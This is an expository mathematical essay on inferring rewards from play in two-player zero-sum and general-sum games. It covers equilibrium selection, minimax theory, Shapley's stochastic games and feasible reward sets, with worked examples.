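# Inferring rewards from two-player zero-sum games, where the choice among equilibria does little harm

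## How rewards are inferred from play, and how several equilibria can mislead

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer assigns a number, the reward, to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the analyst starts with the behaviour of, for example, a driver or a bidder at an auction, and looks for a reward that would account for it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two uses for the answer: a machine can acquire a skill from someone who has it, and a scientist can find out what a natural system is maximising. A reward is also more useful than a record of past moves for predicting behaviour in new situations, since anyone who knows what a driver wants can work out what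 the driver would do on an unfamiliar road.

Drivers and bidders, though, act among other people who are also making choices, which creates another difficulty for inferring their rewards. A game can have several equilibria, or stable patterns of play, and an observer can mistake the players' habit of settling on one of them for a fact about what they want. Researchers commonly exempt two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss, from this concern.

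### What one player's behaviour leaves open

The usual model of a lone decision-maker is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the player's probabilities over actions in each state. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected sum of discounted rewards. The analyst observes the policy, or a sample of moves from it, assumes that it is optimal, and looks for the reward functions that make it optimal. These functions form the feasible set, or the set of fitting rewards. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes this set as all the objectives that the observed expert may be pursuing.

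That set always has more than one member. Let the reward be zero everywhere: every policy then earns exactly nothing, so every policy is optimal, and the zero reward fits any behaviour at all. Or multiply the true reward by 2, or by 1,000. The ranking of policies stays as it was, and a player who maximises exactly does the same things as before. (A player who makes more mistakes when little is at stake does change when the scale changes, so the point holds only for exact maximisers.)

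A less obvious transformation is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run the additions cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which the player cannot change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued such transformations for several kinds of data. More data of the same kind does not rule them out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

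How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the analyst wants to do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues state this precisely. Write f(R) for the data that a reward R produces and g(R) for whatever the analyst means to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R′) = f(R) always implies g(R′) = g(R), that is, if rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same computed result. An unknown scale is harmless to an analyst who only wants to copy good driving on the same road, but the zero reward is not enough for one who wants to know whether the driver cares more about time than about fuel.

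The notation f(R) quietly assumes that a reward determines the data. With several players it may not.

### Payoff matrices, Nash equilibrium and Markov games

In the simplest game, two players each choose one action at the same time and then receive a payoff. A payoff matrix lists one player's payoffs, with a row for each of player 1's actions and a column for each of player 2's. A general-sum game needs two matrices, U₁ for player 1 and U₂ for player 2. In a zero-sum game U₂ = −U₁, so one matrix is enough.

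Players may randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a list of probabilities over a player's actions. A pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. If player 1 uses the probabilities x and player 2 the probabilities y, player 1's expected payoff is xᵀU₁y, the average of the cells of U₁, each weighted by the probability that the players choose that pair of actions.

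A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Every finite game has at least one, possibly in mixed strategies. Equivalently, all the actions a player uses with positive probability earn the same expected payoff against the opponent's strategy, and no unused action earns more. This form of the condition helps to find an equilibrium when the payoffs are known. It is also more useful for inference, because when x and y are known, it gives linear equations and inequalities whose solutions are the payoffs that fit those strategies.

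A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends this over time. It has states, like a Markov decision process, but the next state and each player's reward may depend on what every player does. A Nash equilibrium is now a set of policies such that no player, starting from any state, gains by switching policy while the others keep theirs. When the others' policies are fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the opponents are part of the environment. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to infer rewards by running single-player inverse reinforcement learning once for each player, with everyone else fixed at the observed behaviour. They prove that the observed play is an equilibrium (up to a small error) of the inferred rewards.

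All the ambiguities of the single-player case remain in games. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that the zero payoff matrix is compatible with any equilibrium. It is as uninformative in games as a zero reward is for one player.

### One reward, several behaviours

Many rewards can fit one behaviour, and in games one reward can also have many equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this second problem the equilibrium selection problem. "Selection" here covers whatever determines which equilibrium the players end up in, such as custom, history, communication or luck.

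A single-player problem can have several optimal policies, as when a commuter has two equally fast routes, but those policies all have the same value. The equilibria of a multi-player game need not have the same value, which Freihaut and Ramponi identify as the first fundamental difference from the single-player problem. In a general-sum game, one equilibrium can be better than another for everybody.

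The analyst therefore needs an outside assumption. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) state in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* that an observer must already know the solution concept, meaning the type of equilibrium the players aim for, because nobody can infer it from their actions. Analysts also commonly assume that all the data come from a single equilibrium. Barbara and colleagues build this into their model, in which the learner sees pairs of actions drawn independently each round from one fixed x and one fixed y.

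Multiple equilibria make even checking a candidate reward difficult. Suppose an algorithm proposes the true payoffs and solves the game to predict play, but computes a different equilibrium from the observed one. The prediction differs from the data, so the algorithm rejects the correct payoffs. Fu and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a solution is correct without a list of all the equilibria of a candidate reward.

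### A coordination game read backwards

The inference can go far wrong in a small game where two players each choose A or B. Each player gets a reward of 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, both players choose A or both choose B, and a player who switches alone drops to 0, from 3 in the first case and from 1 in the second. The third is mixed. If player 2 chooses A with probability p, player 1 gets an average of 3p from A and 1 − p from B, and these are equal at p = 1/4. By symmetry, both players choose A a quarter of the time, and each gets 3/4 on average, less than in either pure equilibrium.

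Now let many pairs of players play this game in separate sessions. A share s of the sessions settles on (A,A) and the rest settle on (B,B). An analyst who knows that mismatches pay nothing, but does not know the payoffs u(A) and u(B) for matching, pools the sessions and counts actions. Each player chose A with frequency s. The analyst takes these frequencies for one mixed equilibrium and applies the condition that all the actions in use must earn the same:

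s · u(A) = (1 − s) · u(B), and so u(A)/u(B) = (1 − s)/s.

Only the ratio comes out, since the scale of the payoffs is free anyway. The true ratio is 3 throughout.

| Share of sessions on (A,A) | Inferred u(A)/u(B) |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 9/10 | 1/9 |

The more often the players reach the better outcome, the less the analyst infers it is worth. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities must keep the *other* player indifferent between A and B, so they don't depend on how much the player using them likes A. If my partner chooses A nine times in ten, I can be indifferent only if a match on A is worth very little to me. The analyst gets the right answer at s = 1/4, when players miss the better outcome in three sessions out of four, but only by coincidence. At other values of s, even a million sessions would make the estimate more precise without correcting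 it.

An analyst can find a warning sign in records of both players' choices in each round, but not in each player's totals alone. Two players who each choose A independently with probability 3/4 would mismatch in 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8 of rounds. The pooled sessions contain no mismatches, so they cannot have come from the independent draws that the single-equilibrium model assumes.

Suppose the analyst does notice and separates the sessions. (A,A) is an equilibrium whenever u(A) is at least zero, because a player who leaves it gets zero. Likewise, (B,B) is an equilibrium whenever u(B) is at least zero. Every pair of non-negative payoffs therefore fits the separated data, so the analyst still can't recover the true ratio of 3. The pooled estimate of 1/3 came entirely from the assumption of a single equilibrium and was not a noisy measurement of the players' preferences.

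Equilibrium selection confounds an estimate when the estimate shifts with the equilibria the players settle on, while their payoffs stay the same, and the analyst attributes the shift to the payoffs. In the example, s reflects selection alone, yet the analyst reads it as a preference. A theory of selection could repair the inference. If players settle more often on the equilibrium that gives them a higher payoff, then s = 3/4 is evidence for A, which is the right direction. But the analyst would have to get such a theory from something other than the action counts.

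This problem does not arise for the commuter with two equally fast routes. If the analyst pools the days on one route with the days on the other, the mixture is still an optimal policy, and the analyst correctly concludes that the routes are worth the same to the commuter. In the coordination game, the mixture misleads the analyst because A is good only against a partner who also chooses A. Is a zero-sum game more like the commuter's problem or the coordination game?

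### The claim about zero-sum games

Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, give a short and confident answer. They study zero-sum Markov games in which player 1 receives the reward R(s) in state s and player 2 receives −R(s). They concede that a game may have more than one Nash equilibrium, so that the map from a reward to its equilibrium strategies has many values. Then comes the claim: this "does not pose extra issues", because the value of the game is unique. In their notation the value is

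v\*(s) = max_f min_g v^{f,g}(s; R),

where f and g are the two players' policies and v^{f,g}(s; R) is player 1's expected discounted reward from state s. It is the most that player 1 can guarantee against any opponent, and in a zero-sum game every equilibrium delivers it. The coordination game has no such number, since its three equilibria pay each player 3, 1 and 3/4.

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, but it is less clear what this theorem implies for inferring rewards. The theorem applies to a fixed reward R, whereas an analyst inferring rewards takes the behaviour as fixed and searches over R. Whether the shared value makes the choice among equilibria harmless to that search depends on the quantity the analyst computes, and "harmless" can mean at least four things.

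The claim that equilibrium selection does little harm could refer to the set of rewards that fit the observed play. Selection would then be harmless if an analyst recovered the same set from whichever equilibrium of the true game the players had chosen. A shared value does not guarantee this, because the set depends on which actions the players use and how often, and these can differ between equilibria with the same value.

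A Bayesian analyst works with the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions given a candidate reward. If a reward has several equilibria and nothing specifies which one the players choose, that probability is not well defined. Lin and colleagues give this as the reason an earlier Bayesian method for zero-sum games does not carry over to general-sum ones, and they credit its success in the zero-sum case to "the uniqueness property of the minimax equilibrium". Wang and Klabjan rely on a weaker property, claiming that the value is unique but saying in the same passage that the strategies need not be. A unique value is not enough to define the likelihood, because the probability of the actions depends on the strategies.

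In the sense closest to Wang and Klabjan's work, a loss is the number that a learning algorithm tries to make small. Their algorithm adjusts the reward to narrow the gap between the observed players' performance and that of equilibrium strategies. Any equilibrium gives the same result for the part of this loss that depends only on the game's value. But the loss also includes an observed player's score against an equilibrium opponent, and a flawed player may score better against one equilibrium opponent than against another.

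The last sense concerns later use of the reward, where even a reward that fits the observed play well can be of little use. Fu and colleagues inferred the preferences of one of four bidders in a simulated first-price auction, then lowered the other bidders' average valuations of the item and had the bidder play using the learned reward. With a flexible neural-network reward, the bidder earned 0.223 in the original auction, close to the 0.257 earned by a bidder who knew the true reward. Against the changed opponents, it earned 0.366, about the same as repeating the old bidding strategy (0.386), while the informed bidder earned 0.464. With a reward whose only unknown was the bidder's average valuation, it earned 0.458.

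Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove a sharper result of this kind. In their setting, a leader, such as a ranger patrol, commits to a strategy, and a follower, such as a poacher, responds to it. They construct games in which a learner watches the follower respond to one fixed strategy. However many observations it collects, the learner cannot guarantee, with probability above one half, that the leader's loss from planning on the inferred reward stays below a certain positive constant. Equilibrium selection does not cause this failure, because the follower in their model is slightly noisy and has exactly one response to each of the leader's strategies. The cause is the older ambiguity that many rewards fit the same behaviour, which a proof that selection is harmless in zero-sum games would not remove.

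## One value and interchangeable strategies in two-player zero-sum games

The unique value that Wang and Klabjan rely on goes back to a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Write A for player 1's payoff matrix and u(x, y) = xᵀAy for player 1's expected payoff, which player 1 wants to be large and player 2 wants to be small. The minimax theorem states that

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y).

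On the left, player 1 commits to a strategy, and player 2 sees it and picks the most damaging reply. On the right, player 2 commits and player 1 replies. Committing first can't be an advantage, so the left side is never larger than the right. Von Neumann showed that the two sides are equal if both players may randomise. This shared number is the value of the game, v. A minimax strategy for player 1 earns at least v against every y, and a minimax strategy for player 2 holds player 1 to at most v against every x.

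### The three-column game

Suppose two players play matching pennies, except that player 2 may also sit out. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and both players get 0 if player 2 sits out. The table lists player 1's payoffs.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails | Player 2: sit out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Player 1: tails | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the players could not randomise, the two sides of von Neumann's equation would differ. Player 1 could guarantee only −1, because player 2 has a winning reply to each row, while player 2 could limit player 1 to 0 by sitting out.

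If player 1 chooses heads with probability p, they earn an average of 2p − 1 against heads, 1 − 2p against tails and 0 against sitting out, so their worst-case average is −|2p − 1|. This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0. The value of the game is therefore 0, and player 1's only minimax strategy is (1/2, 1/2).

Player 2 has many minimax strategies. If player 2 uses the probabilities (q₁, q₂, q₃), player 1 earns q₁ − q₂ from heads and q₂ − q₁ from tails. The better of these is |q₁ − q₂|, which is zero exactly when q₁ = q₂. Player 2's minimax strategies are therefore (q, q, 1 − 2q) for every q from 0 to 1/2. Player 2 can sit out every round, toss a fair coin every round, or mix the two. Each of these strategies forms a Nash equilibrium with player 1's fair coin.

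### Why the equilibria share a value and can swap strategies

In a zero-sum game, a pair (x\*, y\*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every x and every y,

u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y).

The left inequality means that player 1 can't gain by changing alone, and the right one means the same for player 2, who gains when u falls. A pair that satisfies both is a saddle point.

Take any two equilibria, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). Then

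u(x₁, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₁).

At (x₁, y₁), player 2 can't lower the payoff by switching to y₂, which gives the first inequality. At (x₂, y₂), player 1 can't raise the payoff by switching to x₁, which gives the second. The other two follow by exchanging the equilibria. Since the chain starts and ends at the same number, all its terms are equal, so the two equilibria have the same value.

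The chain also shows that (x₁, y₂) is an equilibrium. Player 1 can get at most u(x₂, y₂) against y₂, and x₁ achieves this. Player 2 cannot reduce player 1's payoff below u(x₁, y₁) against x₁, and y₂ reduces it to exactly that amount. Neither player can therefore gain by changing strategy alone, as an equilibrium requires. The same argument shows that (x₂, y₁) is an equilibrium.

The argument fails in the previous section's coordination game, where player 2's reluctance to switch strategies constrains only player 2's own payoffs. In a zero-sum game, one player's payoff is the negative of the other's, so both players' reluctance to switch constrains the same number.

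The saddle-point inequalities also connect equilibrium to von Neumann's theorem. Since x\* guarantees player 1 at least the equilibrium payoff and y\* holds player 1 to at most that payoff, the payoff must be v and both strategies must be minimax. Conversely, if both players use minimax strategies, player 1's strategy guarantees at least v and player 2's allows at most v. Neither player can then gain by deviating alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, accordingly describes the equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game as all the pairs of opposing "good strategies".

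Nash used this feature to define solvable games. A game is solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that replacing a player's strategy in one equilibrium with the same player's strategy from another always gives an equilibrium. The solution is the set of all equilibria, and Nash proved that this set is a product. Each player has a list of strategies, and every combination of one strategy from each list is an equilibrium. A player in such a game doesn't need to guess which equilibrium the opponent has in mind, because any strategy from the player's own list will do. Two-person zero-sum games are always solvable in this sense, but many general-sum games are not.

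A strategy can earn the value of the game without being a minimax strategy. If player 2 always sits out in the three-column game, player 1 gets 0 from every strategy, including always playing heads. But always playing heads is not a minimax strategy, because player 2 could switch to tails and win every round. Nash calls a game strongly solvable if a player who leaves an equilibrium strategy without losing anything always reaches another equilibrium. He notes that a zero-sum game is strongly solvable only if it has a saddle point in pure strategies, which the three-column game lacks.

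### Two minimax strategies mean infinitely many

Suppose x and x′ both guarantee player 1 at least v. Let player 1 use x with probability t and x′ with probability 1 − t. Against any y, the mixture earns

t · u(x, y) + (1 − t) · u(x′, y) ≥ t · v + (1 − t) · v = v,

so it is a minimax strategy as well. The same holds for player 2 with the inequality reversed. Each player's minimax strategies thus form a convex set, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its members, and a player who has two minimax strategies has a continuum of them. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, state that when the minimax pair is not unique there are a countable number of such pairs. By this argument that can't be right, and the slip matters to anyone who wants to assign each of them a probability.

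Player 1's strategy x is minimax if it earns at least v against each of player 2's pure strategies, which gives one linear inequality per column. These inequalities define a polytope in the space of mixed strategies, so the whole set can be described by finitely many corners. In the three-column game, player 2's set is a line segment whose corners are "always sit out" and "always toss a fair coin".

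*Structure of Equilibria in N-person Non-cooperative Games*, by Chin, Parthasarathy and Raghavan, observes that in two-person games, zero-sum or not, the set of equilibria is convex exactly when the equilibria are interchangeable. This equivalence fails with three players. In the coordination game, the equilibria are not interchangeable and their set is not convex. Halfway between "both choose A" and "both choose B", each player tosses a fair coin. Choosing A then earns 3/2 on average and choosing B only 1/2, so both players would rather switch to A.

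### How rare it is to have a choice

Most payoff matrices have only one equilibrium. *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games* (Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust, 1949), a RAND report published in 1950, proves that among all matrices of a given size, those with exactly one minimax strategy for each player form an open and everywhere dense set. "Open" means that a game with a unique solution still has a unique solution after any small enough change to its payoffs, and "dense" means that arbitrarily close to any game, even one with many solutions, there is a game with only one.

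Their proof of density uses an algebraic test. The test takes every block of r rows and r + 1 columns from the matrix or its transpose, adds a row of ones to make it square, and computes the determinant. If none of these determinants is zero, each player has a unique minimax strategy. Each determinant is a polynomial in the payoffs, so a matrix with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution passes with probability one. The three-column game fails because the determinant is zero for its two rows with a row of ones beneath them, and also for the small block made from the two equal entries in its last column.

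Small changes to the game illustrate the theorem and show how easily the choice among minimax strategies can disappear or move to the other player. If player 2 must pay player 1 a fee of 0.01 for sitting out, sitting out is a mistake, and player 2's only minimax strategy is the fair coin. If player 1 pays player 2 0.01 for sitting out instead, player 2 should always sit out, and the value drops to −0.01. Player 1 then has a choice, because playing heads with any probability from 0.495 to 0.505 guarantees −0.01. The last column still contains two equal entries, so this altered game also fails the test. If, when player 2 sits out, player 1 instead pays 0.1 after choosing heads and 0.2 after choosing tails, neither player has a choice. Player 1 must play heads with probability 4/7, and player 2 must sit out with probability 20/21 and play tails otherwise.

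This theorem offers an analyst only limited reassurance, because it covers matrices whose entries can vary freely, whereas the rules of a real game often force entries to be equal. A player who folds in poker loses the same stake whatever cards the opponent holds, and in many games the only payoffs are 1, 0 and −1. Near-ties between payoffs also cause trouble in practice. With a fee of 0.01 the solution is unique, but player 2 loses only 0.01 per round by sitting out, and someone who doesn't care about such small sums may well sit out every round.

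Shapley and colleagues also found a relation between the sizes of the two players' solution sets. Each player has some number of actions that appear in at least one minimax strategy. Subtracting one from this number, and then subtracting the dimension of the player's set of minimax strategies, gives the same result for both players. In the three-column game, the result is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 for player 1 and 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 for player 2. If each player has only one minimax strategy, both dimensions are zero, so the two players must use equally many actions. An observer who sees minimax play in which player 1 uses two actions and player 2 uses three can therefore tell, without knowing any payoffs, that the game has other equilibria.

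In games with infinitely many actions, an arbitrarily small change can destroy the uniqueness of a solution, as Shapley and colleagues show with examples of infinite matrices. However, *Most of the two-person zero-sum games have unique solution* (Kenderov and Ribarska, 1988) shows that for a large class of compact action spaces, most games have a unique solution, in a topological sense of "most".

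### A shared value without interchangeability

In zero-sum games, a single chain of inequalities proves both that all equilibria have the same value and that equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. Other games can have one of these properties without the other.

One of Nash's examples is a coordination game in which both players receive 1 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Matching on the first action and matching on the second are both equilibria, with identical payoffs. But if player 1 plays a strategy from one equilibrium and player 2 plays a strategy from the other, both get −10. Nash lists this game as unsolvable. The illustration is imperfect because the game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player tosses a fair coin and expects −4.5.

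Outside zero-sum games, equilibria can all have the same payoffs and still not be interchangeable. In one such game, player 1 always receives 1, and player 2 also receives 1 unless player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B, in which case player 2 receives 0. In every equilibrium, player 2 chooses A for sure if there is any chance that player 1 will choose A, and otherwise may do anything, so both players receive exactly 1. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria, but (A, B) is not, since player 2 would switch to A. Conversely, Nash gives a game in which every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, so the equilibria are interchangeable, but their payoffs differ.

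An argument that relies only on the uniqueness of the value omits interchangeability, which zero-sum games also provide. If an analyst takes player 1's equilibrium strategy from one data set and player 2's from another, interchangeability guarantees that the two strategies form an equilibrium.

### Markov games: one value for each state

Von Neumann's theorem covers a single matrix game, but the games that Wang and Klabjan study run over many rounds and states. Shapley (1953) extended the theorem to such games in *Stochastic Games*. In his games, play stops with some positive probability after every round, which has the same effect on the sums of payoffs as the discount factor γ. His proof, which Kalogiannis (2021) sets out in steps in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, turns the long game into one matrix game per state.

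Guess a number w(s) for what the game is worth to player 1 from each state s. For each state, write down a matrix whose entry for the actions a and b is

r(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) w(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each entry is the immediate reward plus the discounted worth, according to the guess, of wherever the players go next. This is the state's matrix of continuation values. Compute the value of each matrix with von Neumann's theorem, and use the results as the new guess. Let T stand for this whole step, which turns a guess w into a new guess Tw.

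If corresponding entries of two matrices differ by at most d, the values of the matrices also differ by at most d, because a strategy that guarantees v in one guarantees at least v − d in the other. If two guesses, w and w′, differ by at most D in every state, the corresponding matrix entries differ by at most γD, since the rewards are the same and γ multiplies the guesses. So Tw and Tw′ differ by at most γD. Each further application of T multiplies this bound by γ. With γ = 0.9, the difference after 44 applications is less than a hundredth of D.

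Mathematicians call such a step a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point, a guess v that T leaves unchanged. (Two fixed points at distance D would have to satisfy D ≤ γD, which forces D = 0.) This v is the value of the Markov game. Suppose player 1 uses, in every state, a minimax strategy of that state's matrix built from v. Whatever player 2 does, the expected reward in the current round plus γ times the expected v of the next state is at least v(s). Applying this bound round after round shows that player 1's expected discounted rewards over n rounds, plus γⁿ times the expected v of the state reached, total at least v(s). The last term vanishes as n grows, so player 1 is guaranteed at least v(s). Player 2 can hold player 1 to v(s) by the same method.

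This proves that policies built from the states' matrices are optimal. The converse also holds for stationary policies, which use the same probabilities every time the players return to a state. Suppose player 1's policy is optimal from every state but is not minimax in the matrix of some state s. Then player 2 has an action in s for which the immediate reward plus the discounted continuation value is below v(s). By taking this action once and playing a minimax policy from then on, player 2 holds player 1's total value below v(s), so player 1's policy is not optimal from s, a contradiction. A stationary policy is therefore optimal from every state exactly when it is minimax in each state's matrix of continuation values. Optimality from a single starting state is not enough, because such a policy may do anything in states that play never reaches from there.

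Continuation values can greatly change what the players should do, even when a state's immediate rewards stay the same. Suppose the players are in the three-column game with γ = 0.9. Sitting out still pays 0 in that round, but it now sends them to a second state, where player 2 pays player 1 a fine of 1 before they return. The first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. In the first state's matrix, the entries for sitting out become 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so player 2 should never sit out, and the fair coin is the only minimax strategy left.

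Interchangeability carries over to Markov games, since the chain of four inequalities works from each starting state with policies in place of strategies. The proof of convexity does not transfer as directly, because a policy acts repeatedly and its total reward is not linear in its probabilities. Convexity follows instead from Shapley's state-by-state description. In each state, the minimax strategies of a fixed matrix form a convex set, and an optimal policy may pick any member of that set, independently of its picks in other states. *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* (Vrieze, 1987) uses this construction to extend the structural results of Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley to Markov games.

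General-sum Markov games lack the contraction. Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* proves that these games have stationary equilibria, but the proof has to find a fixed point among the strategies instead of the payoffs. It uses Kakutani's theorem, which guarantees at least one fixed point but doesn't rule out others.

For reward inference, Shapley's result is useful as a set of inequalities. Lin, Beling and Cogill write Q(s) for the matrix of continuation values that the observed policies generate in state s, and V(s) for what those policies earn player 1 from s. The observed pair is minimax if and only if, in every state, player 1's strategy earns at least V(s) against each action of player 2, and player 2's strategy gives player 1 at most V(s) for each action of player 1. Their paper earlier defines a minimax pair by the single equation V(s) = value of Q(s), which is too weak. If player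 1 always plays heads in the three-column game while player 2 always sits out, both sides of that equation are 0, but the inequalities correctly reject the pair because player 2 could do better by playing tails.

### Play that the players correlate

Nash equilibrium assumes that the players randomise independently. In records of real play, their actions may be correlated, because the players may react to a common signal or to each other's past moves. Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker concept that allows for this. It is a joint distribution μ over pairs of actions such that neither player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the other player carries on as before.

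In the three-column game, suppose a referee tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the referee tells player 1 to play heads and tells player 2 to play either heads or tails, chosen at random. If it lands tails, the referee tells player 1 to play tails and player 2 to sit out. Player 1 earns 0 on average, and neither player can change that average by switching to a fixed action. So this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though player 2, on being told to play heads, would know that player 1 was about to play heads and would want to play tails instead. Player 1's overall action frequencies are (1/2, 1/2) and player 2's are (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), and both are minimax strategies.

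This holds in every two-player zero-sum game. Let w be player 1's average payoff under μ, and let x and y be the two players' separate action frequencies. A player who commits to a fixed action ignores the signal, and so faces only the opponent's overall frequencies. The equilibrium condition therefore implies that no action earns player 1 more than w against y, and that no action by player 2 holds player 1 below w against x. So y holds player 1 to at most w, and x guarantees player 1 at least w. It follows that w is the value of the game and that x and y are minimax strategies.

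*A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) gives a short proof of this well-known result and of an approximate version. If neither player could gain more than ε by switching to a fixed action, then neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the pair (x, y). This extends the result to players who are still learning. Many learning algorithms have no regret, meaning that in the long run they do about as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. When both players use such algorithms, their joint record approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, so in a zero-sum game their average frequencies approach minimax strategies. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) proves a counterpart for two-player zero-sum Markov games, with each player's separate policy in place of the action frequencies. *Correlated optimin* (2026) includes a proof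 that the payoffs are always v and −v in a correlated equilibrium, where players don't want to change their action even after hearing their own instruction.

The result also covers data pooled from sessions of one game that settle on different equilibria. No player could have gained on average in any session by switching to a fixed action, so none could have gained over all the sessions together. The pooled record is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, in coordination games as well as zero-sum games. If three quarters of the sessions in the earlier coordination game settle on (A, A), each player earns 2.5 on average, compared with 2.25 from always choosing A and 0.25 from always choosing B. But the players' separate frequencies, with each choosing A three quarters of the time, are not an equilibrium of that game, which is why using them misled the analyst. In a zero-sum game, the separate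 frequencies are minimax strategies whatever the mix of sessions, just as the commuter loses no time by alternating between two equally fast routes.

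## What the selected equilibrium changes in the set of fitting rewards

Inferring rewards from a zero-sum game requires finding the payoff matrices under which the observed strategies are minimax. The set of matrices that fit can depend on which equilibrium the players selected.

### What a single observed equilibrium implies

Suppose player 1 has m actions, player 2 has n, and the analyst knows their strategies x and y exactly. A payoff matrix A makes this pair minimax if and only if there is a number v such that

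(xᵀA)ⱼ ≥ v for every column j, and (Ay)ᵢ ≤ v for every row i.

Under the column conditions, player 1 earns at least v by playing x, whatever player 2 does, and under the row conditions, player 1 earns at most v when player 2 plays y, whatever player 1 does. As Lin and colleagues point out, these conditions are linear in the unknown payoffs, so they describe exactly the set an analyst has to search.

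In any Nash equilibrium, all the actions a player uses earn the same payoff. So every column player 2 uses yields exactly v against x, and every row player 1 uses yields exactly v against y. Unused actions only have to satisfy an inequality.

This makes it possible to count how much an observation pins down. If player 1 uses k actions, their expected payoffs must all be equal, which takes k − 1 equations. If player 2 uses l actions, the same reasoning gives l − 1 more. The fitting matrices therefore have

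mn − (k − 1) − (l − 1)

free dimensions, or independent ways to change the payoffs without breaking an equation. In a game with ten actions each, all of them in use, 82 of the 100 dimensions remain free even if the analyst knows both strategies perfectly.

The same reasoning applies to general-sum games, where the rows of U₁ must satisfy the same kind of condition against y, and the columns of U₂ against x. These conditions are also linear, and the true payoffs always satisfy them if (x, y) is an equilibrium. The reduction to single-player problems by Fu and colleagues does not require a unique equilibrium either. There are still k − 1 and l − 1 equations, but they now constrain 2mn unknown payoffs. Assuming a zero-sum game helps the analyst by halving the number of unknowns, but this benefit is unrelated to equilibrium selection.

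Valid conditions can still be very weak. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but both hunting hare is also an equilibrium. If the analyst sees both choose stag, the only conditions are that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone. One matrix that fits gives each hunter a reward of 2 if both choose stag, 0 if their choices differ and −1 if both choose hare. Under this matrix, both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium, so an analyst who adopted the matrix would misjudge how else the hunters might behave.

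The zero-sum structure also does not reduce the amount of data needed. Barbara and colleagues derive the same rates for estimating the set of fitting rewards in zero-sum and general-sum games. Any advantage of zero-sum games must appear when the analyst's records come from more than one equilibrium.

### Records from different sessions

Suppose the analyst has player 1's choices from one session and player 2's from another, perhaps because each session's records cover only one player. In the coordination game, player 1's session may have settled on A and player 2's on B. An analyst who treats (A, B) as an equilibrium concludes that player 1 likes A at least as much as B when player 2 chooses B. Player 1's true payoffs in that case are 0 for A and 1 for B, so the analyst's conclusion rules out the true rewards.

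In a zero-sum game, the true reward matrix satisfies the equilibrium conditions even if the two players' strategies come from different equilibria of that game. Such equilibria are interchangeable, so the two strategies together also form an equilibrium.

Both players have a choice in a version of matching pennies where either can sit out, with a payoff of 0 whenever anyone does. In one session both players toss fair coins, and in another both always sit out. If the analyst combines player 1's strategy from the first session with player 2's from the second, the true game still fits, but the mismatched pair carries a different amount of information than either session. The coin-tossing session leaves seven of the nine dimensions free, the other session leaves all nine, and the mismatched pair leaves eight.

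Pooling play from different equilibria also keeps the true payoff matrix in the fitted set, because in a zero-sum game the pooled frequencies are themselves minimax strategies. In the coordination game, pooling could lead the analyst to rule out the true payoffs.

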